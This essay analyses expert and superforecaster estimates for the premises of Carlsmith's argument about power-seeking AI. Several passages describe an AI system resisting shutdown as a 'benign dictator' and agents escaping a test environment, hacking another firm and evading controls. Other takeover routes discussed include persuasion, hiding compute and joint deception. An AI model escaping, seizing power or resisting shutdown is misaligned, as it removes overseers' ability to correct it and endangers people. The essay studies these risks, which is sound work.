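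Aschenbrenner considers the same damage much weaker evidence. He told Open Philanthropy that damage on the scale of climate change seemed quite plausible, since a committed terrorist group could already do a lot without powerful AI. He thinks people can fail to prevent such damage and still be able to prevent a takeover.

So it is safer to compare the joint figures than the separate answers, which Garfinkel also found hard to give. This changes the earlier division of the spread among eight reviewers, in which High-Impact Failures had a share of 17% and Disempowerment 25%. Shares calculated from covariances can be added, so correction as a whole accounts for about 42%, compared with 25% for Alignment Difficulty. The total is larger partly because it covers two premises, but both are about the same process. Reviewers who seemed to disagree mainly about whether people can build safe systems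 disagreed at least as much about whether people can cope with unsafe ones. (The superforecasters' later answers of 25% and 5% give a joint figure of about 1%.)

### Why people might contain the damage

Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that human society is a collection of "depraved agents" that keep each other in check. His example of a misaligned agent was China, which he thought was probably seeking power. It has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Amazon isn't very well aligned with human objectives either, he said, but society still manages to direct it more or less toward them. He expected society to do the same with AI. An APS system that suddenly appeared in 2021 might be unstoppable, but he thought such systems would actually arrive in a world that already had many other powerful AI systems.

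Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems wouldn't necessarily prevent humans from losing power. He imagined very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check while humans still had no power. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also depends on humans, together with the tools they control, staying competitive with the misaligned systems.

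This could happen in two ways. People could learn to build safe APS systems as capable as the unsafe ones, or they could rely on other advantages, such as less agentic AI tools, control of computing power and existing military forces. Carlsmith considered the second option a temporary fix at best if AI keeps improving, and he thought this was the main source of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner. The value of a temporary fix depends on what people do with the extra time. Aschenbrenner imagined a frightening warning shot leading to a moratorium on APS systems, during which researchers would use narrower AI to solve alignment. Carlsmith agreed that weaker systems might help in this way, but he doubted that many systems would be dangerous enough to cause a worldwide moratorium and still too weak to succeed.

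Aschenbrenner thought gaining control of infrastructure and armies would depend heavily on hacking, and he expected advanced AI to defend against that. Carlsmith answered that attackers may have the advantage there too, and that a system could also gain power by persuading people or trading with them. Aschenbrenner also didn't think it would be very hard to tell one AI system to fight another, as the American and Chinese militaries would surely do. Carlsmith was less sure, because the system told to fight would by assumption be liable to seize power itself on some inputs, and its owners would be tempted to give it more autonomy and resources to help it win.

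Aschenbrenner argued that a system would need a large share of the world's computing power to take over, and that a government could send the navy to intercept chip shipments or fire missiles at data centres. This is one of his better points, because people can find and destroy chips and data centres. Carlsmith replied that training uses most of the computing power, so a trained system may need far less to be dangerous. It might also hide, buy computing power or operate under a government's protection, and the people who could order missile strikes might not be convinced of the danger in time.

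Aschenbrenner found it hard to believe that many different systems would all turn out misaligned and then deceive people together. Carlsmith replied that the systems wouldn't need to cooperate or even communicate to all be misaligned, because if nobody knows how to build a safe APS system, everybody's systems will be unsafe for the same reason. But he found the doubt about joint deception somewhat reassuring. If AI improves slowly, he expected complicated bargaining between humans and various AI systems, rather than a single bloc of machines opposed to all of humanity.

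Aschenbrenner was also confident because he thought people are usually too cautious about new technology. He noted that authorities had halted the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and that no country had deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster, despite the advantage it could have gained. Carlsmith found this helpful, but cited gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as an example of too little caution.

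Levinstein wanted the report to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs. Alignment Difficulty can be true even if some developers build safe systems, and the outcome could then depend on how many safe systems there are and what they control. He also raised advantages humans may have apart from intelligence. One example in Carlsmith's report is that most of the world's infrastructure is designed for human use. But Levinstein also said that people might simply give AI systems power, in which case cyber defences and missiles would not help.

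Anonymous 2 suggested that human misuse of AI might trigger the warnings and feedback loops. If criminals caused a disaster using an AI system that was only following orders, governments might impose controls that also protected people from misaligned systems. That would help with one problem in Carlsmith's account, because a system following a criminal's orders, unlike a misaligned one, has no motive to wait until people can't stop it.

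Thorstad gave permanent disempowerment a 0.5% probability, assuming that APS systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. On his estimate, humans would keep or regain control in 199 of 200 such cases. His figure seems low even though the word "permanent" makes Disempowerment harder to satisfy, since people might lose power and later regain it. Aschenbrenner, who argued at much greater length that humans would correct such failures, gave a figure forty times higher.

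### Missing and wasted warnings

Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots and that there are many ways not to get suitable ones. He also doubted that civilisation would respond adequately. These are separate worries, and Nanda suggested treating warning shots as a separate variable. For example, if the probability of a suitable warning is 60%, and the probability of an adequate response to it is also 60%, the probability of being saved this way is 36%.

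Soares expected few warnings from failures that do a trillion dollars of damage. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that a system can do that much damage without being able to kill everyone only within a narrow range of ability. He thought AI might cross this range quickly because the usefulness of thinking can rise suddenly as its quality rises slowly. For example, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. An AI system that had taken a long time to get from the level of a rat to that of a monkey in some field might pass through that narrow range in a weekend.

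Carlsmith wasn't sure this holds for technology in general. The first powered aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and engineers needed time to build ones that could cross the Atlantic. But he found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing, and was considering changing his answer on Disempowerment to allow for a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and total loss of control. Doubling that answer to 80% would have raised the product of his six probabilities to about 10%.

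A narrow range wouldn't make High-Impact Failures less likely, because a takeover would surely cause more than a trillion dollars of damage even if no smaller disaster came first. A narrow range would also make Disempowerment more likely, because people would have a chance to recover in fewer of the worlds with that much damage. This is why Soares and Kokotajlo can expect few useful warnings and still give 90% or more for both premises.

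Soares expected people to waste a warning even if they got one. He called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and bet that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research. He thought that research had huge risks, doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics behind it. AI, by contrast, has enormous businesses behind it, and many people can already see its benefits. He predicted that someone would explain away each AI failure by saying the system had only made the mistake because it was too stupid.

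Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters than the pandemic. He described a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon. People stop it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could easily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to change people's minds, but thought it wouldn't happen because so few systems would be capable of that much damage but no more.

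The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel asked whether he should imagine a single disaster, or one set of systems removing a "unit" of human agency one year and another set removing a further unit the next.

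Carlsmith replied that the piecemeal version could happen, but he was more optimistic if it was slow, because people might notice and coordinate to stop it. He put more weight on two faster possibilities. In one, some AI systems gain an advantage decisive enough to get nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways over a few years, probably fewer than five, without any coordinated rebellion. That would leave little time for the kind of international agreement that climate change has needed for decades.

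### What a single warning shot could settle

A hypothetical incident shows how hard these expectations would be to test. Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test environment and break into another company's computers to get something that would help with their task. The company notices within days, and the developer shuts the agents down.

Suppose also that the developer pauses training for a month and tightens its controls. Later that year it releases a more capable model, and one of the new agents gets around the new controls.

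The break-in wouldn't be a high-impact failure in Carlsmith's sense, because the damage would be far less than a trillion dollars. But it would fit his description of a warning shot, since the agents would have broken out of a contained environment and taken something they weren't supposed to have.

Optimists such as Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner could say that correction had worked. People found the break-in quickly and stopped the agents, and the company paused training for a month despite having a lot of money at stake. Soares predicted that a warning shot probably wouldn't even slow the momentum behind AI research, but the pause would seem to have slowed it at least a little.

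Kokotajlo and Soares could answer that the pause was short and the more capable model arrived anyway. The second failure would also resemble what Carlsmith feared would happen if repairs fixed one failure but left its cause in place.

Aschenbrenner doubted that AI systems would work together against people, but he was thinking of systems built by rivals, such as the American and Chinese militaries. If many agents had cooperated in the break-in, that would make such cooperation more plausible, but only among agents from one company.

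One such case couldn't decide between the two camps, because both could have expected something like it. Suppose the optimists would have given a 90% probability to a contained incident followed by temporary pauses, and the pessimists 70%. Someone who started out undecided between them should then move only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

in favour of the optimists. The pessimists' main prediction is about what happens when systems are good enough to hide their attempts, or when stopping costs a company its lead and its competitors carry on. An incident that people discovered within days would say little about the first, and a one-month pause would say little about the second. It would be more informative if several competing companies gave up a profitable generation of models for a year, or if one of them resumed training while knowing that it hadn't fixed the problem.

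### Whether losing power must be a disaster

Carlsmith gave Catastrophe 95% but said he hadn't thought about it much. Someone optimistic about what misaligned systems would do with the world could reject it. One reason for such optimism is the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the same good things. Carlsmith didn't expect this to happen just because some goals are objectively right. He argued that if people train a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't cause it to want to win, or to reduce poverty.

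He took another possible reason more seriously, that intelligent agents might find it useful to cooperate and treat each other well. But highly intelligent humans have committed many atrocities, and the benefits of cooperation depend on how much power each side has. AI systems far more powerful than humans might gain little from treating them well. He also mentioned that AI systems that took power might be conscious and happy, which could give their future some value even if humans had no part in it.

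Aschenbrenner gave 50%, for two reasons he explained to Open Philanthropy. First, he thought people would fight a system with obviously terrible goals and probably win, so a system that did gain power would more likely have goals that were only slightly wrong. For example, it might maximise GDP, correctly understood, and neglect opera. He compared this to a victory by a political party one dislikes, rather than a takeover by the Nazis. Second, he didn't consider present-day society very well aligned either, so he saw less to lose.

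The share of successful misaligned systems that have terrible goals depends on how often people stop those systems compared with milder ones. Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, half with terrible goals and half with mildly wrong ones. If people stop 90% of the terrible systems and 20% of the mild ones, 5 terrible and 40 mild systems get through, so 11% of the successful systems have terrible goals. If people stop 20% of each, half of the successful systems do. Carlsmith rejected Aschenbrenner's conclusion largely because he thought that in most worlds where the first five premises are true, people would have wanted to prevent the loss of power but couldn't.

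He also doubted that mildly wrong goals would have mild results. GDP and human welfare usually rise together now, but a powerful system that maximised GDP might find ways to raise it that did nothing for people. He worries about systems whose goals would have very little to do with what humans care about, rather than systems that are evil in the way the Nazis were.

Aschenbrenner's other reason was that AI might end up with better values than ours. Evolution is crude, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he didn't see why training couldn't do the same. Since he couldn't tell in advance whether it would, he halved the probability. Carlsmith asked whether he thought a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would acquire something like human morality. Carlsmith believes that what is right for humans to pursue is closely tied to what humans happen to care about,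 so he had no reason to expect a machine with a different history to arrive at it. Someone who believes that any intelligent mind could discover moral facts and would want to follow them can be more hopeful, and better evidence about AI would not settle that disagreement by itself.

Aschenbrenner's 50% for Catastrophe is hard to compare with the other answers because his 20% for Disempowerment mostly left out the milder cases, as he told Open Philanthropy. If he had included them, he would have given a higher probability for Disempowerment and a lower one for Catastrophe, perhaps 40% and 25%, which multiply to the same 10% as his actual answers.

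Garfinkel gave 75% and raised three considerations with Open Philanthropy. The first is that competition may determine what digital minds are like, regardless of whether people solve alignment. If only highly competitive kinds survive, the future could end up with much the same minds whether or not humans stay in charge for a while. Carlsmith found this a helpful addition.

The second is that a misaligned system could care about human welfare and equality, and differ from what people wanted mainly by refusing to be switched off. Garfinkel compared it to a benign dictator who is good in most ways but determined to remain dictator. If human values are likely to get worse over time, the current generation might prefer this. Garfinkel wasn't sure that it counts as disempowerment if ordinary people have as much freedom as they do today. Carlsmith was inclined to say that it doesn't, as long as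 they can still direct a lot of resources as they like. In that case the example makes Disempowerment less likely and doesn't affect Catastrophe.

Garfinkel's third consideration is that humans, if they kept their power, might enslave AI systems that deserve better, allow far fewer of them to exist than would be ideal, or create many that suffer. If people would never give up power on purpose, losing it by accident could be the better outcome.

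Tarsney, who gave 80%, similarly found it plausible that in the worlds where AI systems take power, humans ought to have given it to them and didn't. Carlsmith is sympathetic to part of this, since he thinks advanced AI systems may have moral claims, including claims to political rights, and that sharing power with them may turn out to be right. But he wants humans to make that choice after they have had time to understand what is at stake. Even if AI systems deserved a share of power, Tarsney's point wouldn't show that they deserved all of it, or that the particular systems willing to seize it would use it well.

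These arguments matter because Ord's definition compares two futures. If the future under human control would be worth 100 on some scale and the future under AI control 10, losing control destroys 90% of the value. If the human future would be worth only 20 because humans would treat AI systems so badly, losing control destroys half. It is unclear whether that counts as a drastic reduction.

The definition also leaves open how to value a set of possible futures. If only the best possible future counts, AI rulers haven't closed off anything as long as they could create a wonderful world, even if they never will. If the expected value counts, learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could qualify as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith notes both problems but doesn't try to solve them.

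Reviewers' opinions on Catastrophe don't closely follow their opinions on the rest of the argument. Thorstad and Kokotajlo, whose overall estimates are 0.00002% and 65%, both gave it 98%. The superforecasters later gave it 40%, lower than any reviewer except Anonymous 2, who may have misread the premise. But the ethical dispute over Catastrophe changes the totals less than the dispute about correction. If Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 95% for Catastrophe, the product of his probabilities would rise only from 0.5% to 1%. If he instead kept his 50% and accepted Kokotajlo's answers on High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, it would rise to 3.4%.

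## Superforecasters' estimates of the same premises

Good Judgment had selected its superforecasters for accurate forecasts on other subjects, so they provided a different kind of check from the twelve reviewers. They eventually gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%.

### Two rounds of forecasts

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, initiated the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed that November, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding. It recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report and make separate forecasts about artificial general intelligence.

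In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the questions individually. Good Judgment classed 10 of them as AI experts and 11 as non-experts. Seventeen agreed to publish their reviews, and the four who declined were all AI experts. Their survey was very similar to the earlier reviewers' form but added one question about whether multiplying six answers biases the result. The report they reviewed contained Carlsmith's probabilities, so any anchoring should have pulled their estimates toward his 5%.

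Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters joined them. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a final round and took the median of everyone's last forecast. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Carlsmith corrected two people's entries in the public spreadsheet of first-round answers. One AI expert had answered every question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness. This distorted the medians, so Carlsmith averaged each pair. For one non-expert, the spreadsheet showed 0.01% on several questions where Carlsmith thought the written review supported something else, such as "Less than .5%" or no answer. Neither correction affects the May 2023 figures.

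The expert who gave two sets of answers had run into an ambiguity in Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. It requires "reasonable accuracy", and people can disagree about what is reasonable. Garfinkel had suggested to Open Philanthropy defining an APS system more simply, as a system that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it very significant and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith preferred his own definition because Garfinkel's would include systems that can write plans for gaining such power but don't pursue any objectives with them.

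### Where the panel and Carlsmith part ways

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters' final round, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
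| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying its medians gives about a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his 21%. The panel was much more optimistic about High-Impact Failures, and these differences nearly cancel out. Including its median for that fourth premise gives a 10% chance of trillion-dollar failures by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%.

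The panel and Carlsmith disagree mainly about what would happen after such a failure. His last two figures give a 38% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, and the panel's give 2%. Disempowerment matters most because his answer is eight times the panel's, compared with 2.4 times on Catastrophe. The Catastrophe gap is larger only in percentage points (55 compared with 35). If the panel adopted his 40% on Disempowerment and changed nothing else, the product of its medians would rise from 0.2% to 1.7%. Adopting his 95% on Catastrophe instead would raise it only to 0.5%.

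A 5% answer on Disempowerment means a 95% chance that humans keep or regain control even after misaligned AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Aschenbrenner had given a fairly similar answer, 20%, arguing that armies, rival AI systems and control over computing power would contain the failure.

Forecasters could also give a low probability because they have trouble picturing the event. Garfinkel had told Open Philanthropy that he found it hard to assign a probability to the report's central hypothesis, partly because he wasn't sure how misaligned systems would exert power or how the world would get to that point. A forecaster can reasonably be suspicious of a catastrophe that nobody can describe in detail. But people facing a much more capable opponent may not be able to describe in advance how they would lose, so the lack of a clear story is only modest evidence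 that they would win.

Between September and May, the medians rose for the first three premises and fell for the last three. This looks like a considered shift toward the view that dangerous systems are likely but people will cope with them. The cause is hard to tell, because during those eight months the forecasters argued with one another, new people joined and AI improved.

### The individual forecasts

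The forecasters' answers varied widely around the medians. First-round answers ranged from 0.001% to 100% on High-Impact Failures, from 0% to 70% on Disempowerment, and from 0.1% to 100% on Catastrophe. Most overall estimates were below 1%, but five of the 21 forecasters gave 5% or more. The highest clear estimate was 15%, though one forecaster answered "20% or around 0%".

The optimistic forecasters doubted different premises. One AI expert gave 100% to both Incentives and Alignment Difficulty, but 0.001% to High-Impact Failures. A non-expert gave 100% to both Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures but only 20% to Disempowerment, for an overall estimate of 12%. Another expert gave 2% to High-Impact Failures and 50% to Disempowerment. Anonymous 1 had similarly given them 10% and 90%.

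For that reason, it is again better to multiply each person's answers on High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. The median product is 1.6% and the highest is 21%, compared with Carlsmith's 26%. All 21 superforecasters were therefore more confident than Carlsmith that people would correct unsafe systems before losing control, while half of the twelve reviewers were less confident than he was. This is the clearest difference between the two groups, and it doesn't depend on the averaging method.

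The AI experts and non-experts also differed from each other. (These medians use only answers that consist of a single number.)

| Premise | Ten AI experts | Eleven non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |
| Overall estimate | 0.15% | 0.35% |

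The experts thought dangerous systems were more likely and large failures less likely, but the groups are too small for either difference to be very reliable. For example, the experts' 13.5% on High-Impact Failures is the midpoint between one person's 7% and another's 20%.

The difference on Catastrophe is too large to dismiss in the same way. Six of the ten experts gave 20% or less, compared with one of the ten non-experts who answered with a single number. This is strange, because the premise is largely a matter of ethics and knowing more about AI shouldn't affect the answer so much.

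Superforecasters who gave a low probability for Catastrophe also tended to give a low one for Disempowerment. The median for Disempowerment was 5% among the seven who gave Catastrophe 20% or less, and 20% among the 11 who gave it 75% or more. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the spread in the Catastrophe answers, that people disagreed about whether mild outcomes count as disempowerment, a problem that also made Aschenbrenner's answers hard to compare with others. Superforecasters who counted many harmless outcomes should have given a high figure for Disempowerment and a low one for Catastrophe.

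A simpler possibility is that some people forgot to assume the earlier premises. One expert gave 5% to Disempowerment, 6% to Catastrophe and 5% to the overall risk. This person's six answers multiply to 0.007%, about 700 times less than the stated 5%. Another expert gave 15%, 10% and 15%, and that person's six answers multiply to 0.4%. These answers make more sense if both people were estimating how likely the events were to happen at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because two other experts with low answers on Catastrophe gave overall estimates that match the product of their six answers.

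### Three puzzles in the panel's figures

The final medians multiply to about 0.2%, while the median overall estimate is 1%. Nobody has to have made a mistake for this to happen. Suppose that three people each answer two questions:

| Person | First answer | Second answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

The median answer to each question is 5%, so the product of the medians is 0.25%. But the median of the individual products is 3%, twelve times as high, even though everyone multiplied correctly. Like A and B, different superforecasters were optimistic at different steps.

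Multiplying the medians can also give a figure that is too high. In the first round it gave 0.9%, but the median of the individual products was only 0.14%. The 1% is therefore the better summary of the final round, because it is the median answer to the question itself, while the 0.2% may not match anyone's estimate. However, the 1% may include answers from people who, like the two experts, gave overall estimates far above the products of their premise estimates.

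The panel's median was 80% for Timelines but only 40% for AGI by 2070. Carlsmith noted that the two figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he wasn't sure the difference justified so large a gap. An APS system could exist in a world where AI still can't do many ordinary jobs. If every world with AGI also has feasible APS systems, the two medians imply that AGI hasn't arrived by 2070 in half of the worlds where APS systems are feasible.

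The Timelines premise is also only about whether building the systems is feasible, while the other question asked whether AGI would exist. This difference explains less than it seems to, because the panel was 90% confident that people would have strong incentives to build such systems.

Superforecasters' answers about AGI depend heavily on the question's wording. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a separate tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, gave a probability of about 21% for AGI by 2050. In a survey after that tournament, they gave only 13% by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The survey's definition required cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. This definition lowered the probability by more than the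 extra twenty years raised it.

The last puzzle is that the panel gave a 6% chance of extinction or a drastic loss of future potential by 2200 through loss of control of AGI, on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. Six percent looks hard to square with 1%, but the questions have different conditions and deadlines. Since the panel gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, the 6% contributes

40% × 6% = 2.4%

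to the total risk by 2200. If the whole 1% risk by 2070 falls in worlds with AGI, it amounts to 2.5% in those worlds. The remaining 3.5 percentage points would then cover the following 130 years. The later question also doesn't require the six premises, so it includes catastrophes that come about in other ways. The figures fit together tolerably well, although they would be much harder to reconcile if the panel's real estimate for 2070 were 0.2%.

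The 2070 deadline therefore explains part of the panel's optimism. The 6% is more relevant to anyone who cares whether AI ever destroys humanity's future. It is still well below the FTX Future Fund's own answer of 15% to nearly the same question. The Fund had set prize thresholds at 7% and 35%, and the panel's estimate was just below the lower one.

### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

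Carlsmith said he had shifted his views somewhat toward the superforecasters', but not heavily. He said this was mainly because the written arguments he had read so far hadn't moved him much, he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers without persuasive arguments, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less risky than he does.

His reason based on the written arguments is the weakest, and he raised the main objection to it himself. He suspected that people often agree on which considerations matter but disagree on how much weight to give them. Weighing considerations is hard to argue about and may be where successful forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, their skill would show in their probabilities but not necessarily in their essays, so an unimpressive essay would be a poor reason to disregard the probability that came with it.

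The claim that he had already allowed for disagreement is better, and a little arithmetic shows how much it can excuse. Suppose Carlsmith started at 10% and would have gone up to 13% if the panel had reached similar or higher figures than his. His expected estimate after seeing the results must equal his estimate beforehand. If he had thought a lower result and a similar or higher one equally likely, a lower result should have brought him down to 7%. If he had been 75% confident of a lower result, it need only have brought him down to 9%, because

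0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 13% = 10%.

Carlsmith accepted this reasoning. He thought he would have considered a lower result more likely, though he hadn't written down a forecast. Expecting disagreement can justify a small update, but it can't justify making no update unless he would also have ignored a panel that agreed with him.

Carlsmith was least willing to defer on Catastrophe, which he considered substantially a question of philosophy and ethics. That seems fair, but replacing only the panel's 40% on that premise with his 95% raises its overall estimate from 1% to about 2.4%, which is still not close to his.

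Carlsmith compared himself with the specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. The specialists' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, one participant disputed that the superforecasters had engaged with the arguments in any depth, writing that "barely any arguing happened, at least in my subgroup". Another participant reported losing motivation when faced with questions about some sixty possible causes of extinction.

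These complaints weaken the tournament as evidence of what superforecasters believe after careful thought. They apply less to Good Judgment's project, in which people reviewed a single report and then had months to question one another.

The Institute's adversarial collaboration, run in April and May 2023, is a better test of whether more effort would have changed their minds. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved much toward the other. The groups began roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, and learning the answer to one of the most important short-term questions they identified would be expected to close the gap by only about one point.

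Lack of effort therefore seems unlikely to explain the superforecasters' low estimates. But the Institute had recruited people who strongly disagreed, so their stubbornness is weaker evidence about a typical superforecaster. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, but the answers suggest that many sceptics were more doubtful that the danger would come soon than that it existed.

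### How far forecasting skill carries over

Carlsmith's remaining reason was that the superforecasters' record is less proven over long periods. Good Judgment had mostly selected them for their accuracy on questions that resolved soon enough to score. Nobody has scored forecasts about 2070, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* makes the same point about the tournament's superforecasters.

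Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* accepts that some forecasting teams do better than large crowds and simple statistical rules, but treats whether they also do better than experts as a separate question. The distinction matters here because Carlsmith and several of the reviewers had spent far longer on AI risk than most superforecasters.

One critic has argued that superforecasters' opinions on AI should hardly count, because people should defer only to those with a visible record in the exact field, or to groups like mathematicians whose members have been strongly selected for being right about it. By that standard, almost nobody deserves deference on whether AI will take power from humans, including the people most worried about it. The specialists in the 2022 tournament had also been selected in another way, since about 42% of them had attended meetups of the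 effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Forecasters with good records also disagree about AI. As of January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The tournament's superforecasters had given about 1% and 21%, though the two groups may have defined AGI differently. In a comment on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a reader asked why the team's 25% for AI risk was ten times the 2–2.5% on Metaculus. Neither of those risk figures is an estimate of Carlsmith's conclusion by 2070, so neither is directly comparable to the panel's 1%.

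Superforecasters' more recent answers suggest earlier AGI than the Good Judgment panel expected in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 results, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most members of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2047. These answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047, whereas the Good Judgment panel gave a 40% chance by 2070. The people and definitions differ, so the 23-year gap doesn't precisely measure how far opinion has moved.

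Earlier AGI would have little direct effect on the panel's result, because the panel had already given the Timelines premise 80%. Raising that to 100% and keeping the other premises the same would increase the panel's overall estimate from 1% to 1.25%. The indirect effect could be larger, because earlier systems would have more time to do damage before the deadline. A forecaster who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have underestimated how hard it would be to stop.

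## Objections to dividing the risk into six steps

Seven of the twelve reviewers had some complaint about the way Carlsmith divided the risk, apart from what they thought of his probabilities.

| Objection | Reviewer | What the reviewer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: only catastrophe gets a list of conditions | Soares | A list of what has to go right for humanity to survive |
| | Lifland | An estimate of the chance of reaching a lasting safe state |
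| Method: multiplying many steps gives too low a figure | Soares, Kokotajlo | An overall estimate above the product |
| Scope: the premises miss something | Anonymous 2 | Attention to the correlation between human misuse of AI and misalignment |
| | Lifland | Attention to routes to catastrophe outside the premises |
| The cuts: the steps are in the wrong places | Garfinkel | No separate High-Impact Failures premise |
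| | Anonymous 1 | A simpler argument with less detail and precision |
| | Nanda | A separate step for warning shots |

Soares came closest to rejecting the six-step framing. He feared that Carlsmith's 5% estimate depended mainly on the decision to list conditions for catastrophe rather than for survival. But he also multiplied conditional probabilities to reach his own figure, and he ended by praising the report's kind of analysis. Kokotajlo answered all six questions but refused to accept the probability obtained by multiplying his answers. The others only wanted amendments. Garfinkel, for instance, told Open Philanthropy that the project made sense to him.

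### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the alleged error of reaching a falsely low probability by splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. The usual example is from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each one, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

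A candidate who survives three stages is probably a better campaigner than people thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should go up. Soares thinks Silver overlooked a connection of this kind. Still, a single surprising result can't prove that 2% was too low.

Even high probabilities shrink quickly when there are six of them:

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%, and 0.90⁶ ≈ 53%.

This arithmetic is correct. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones, should think the conclusion is only slightly more likely than not. But 90% already feels like a strong opinion, and people hesitate to go higher. If someone's considered answers were all 98%, the product would be 89%. Lowering each answer to 90% would reduce the product to 53%.

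A commenter on Carlsmith's collection of reviews took this further, arguing that anyone can add true but pointless conditions to an argument, such as the universe not having suddenly decayed in the meantime. If people are too modest to go above 99% on any of them, ten such conditions lower the result by about a tenth. The commenter concluded that giving a condition a probability near 100% shouldn't need more justification than leaving it out.

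A larger error comes from forgetting to assume the earlier premises. Suppose there are four premises and two kinds of possible world, equally likely. In hard worlds each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and in easy worlds 10%. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world this is should give each premise, considered alone, 50%. Multiplying those answers gives

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%.

But the true probability that all four hold is

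0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%,

more than five times as high. The difference arises because each true premise is evidence of being in a hard world, which makes the next premise more likely.

| Premise | Probability considered alone | Probability assuming the earlier premises | Halfway between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 66% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
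| Product | 6% | 33% | 16% |

Multiplying the probabilities for the four steps gives the right answer if the person uses the third column. A person who remembers to update, but only half as much as they should, gets half the true figure. Carlsmith's questionnaire asked for conditional probabilities, but it couldn't ensure that people updated enough.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares expected conditional probabilities to become more extreme in later steps, because if the first two stages on someone's list have already happened, whatever produced the list was probably at least partly right. Carlsmith agreed and looked for a hidden factor that could connect his premises. His candidates were that AI improves very fast or in one place, that civilisation is generally incompetent, and that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general".

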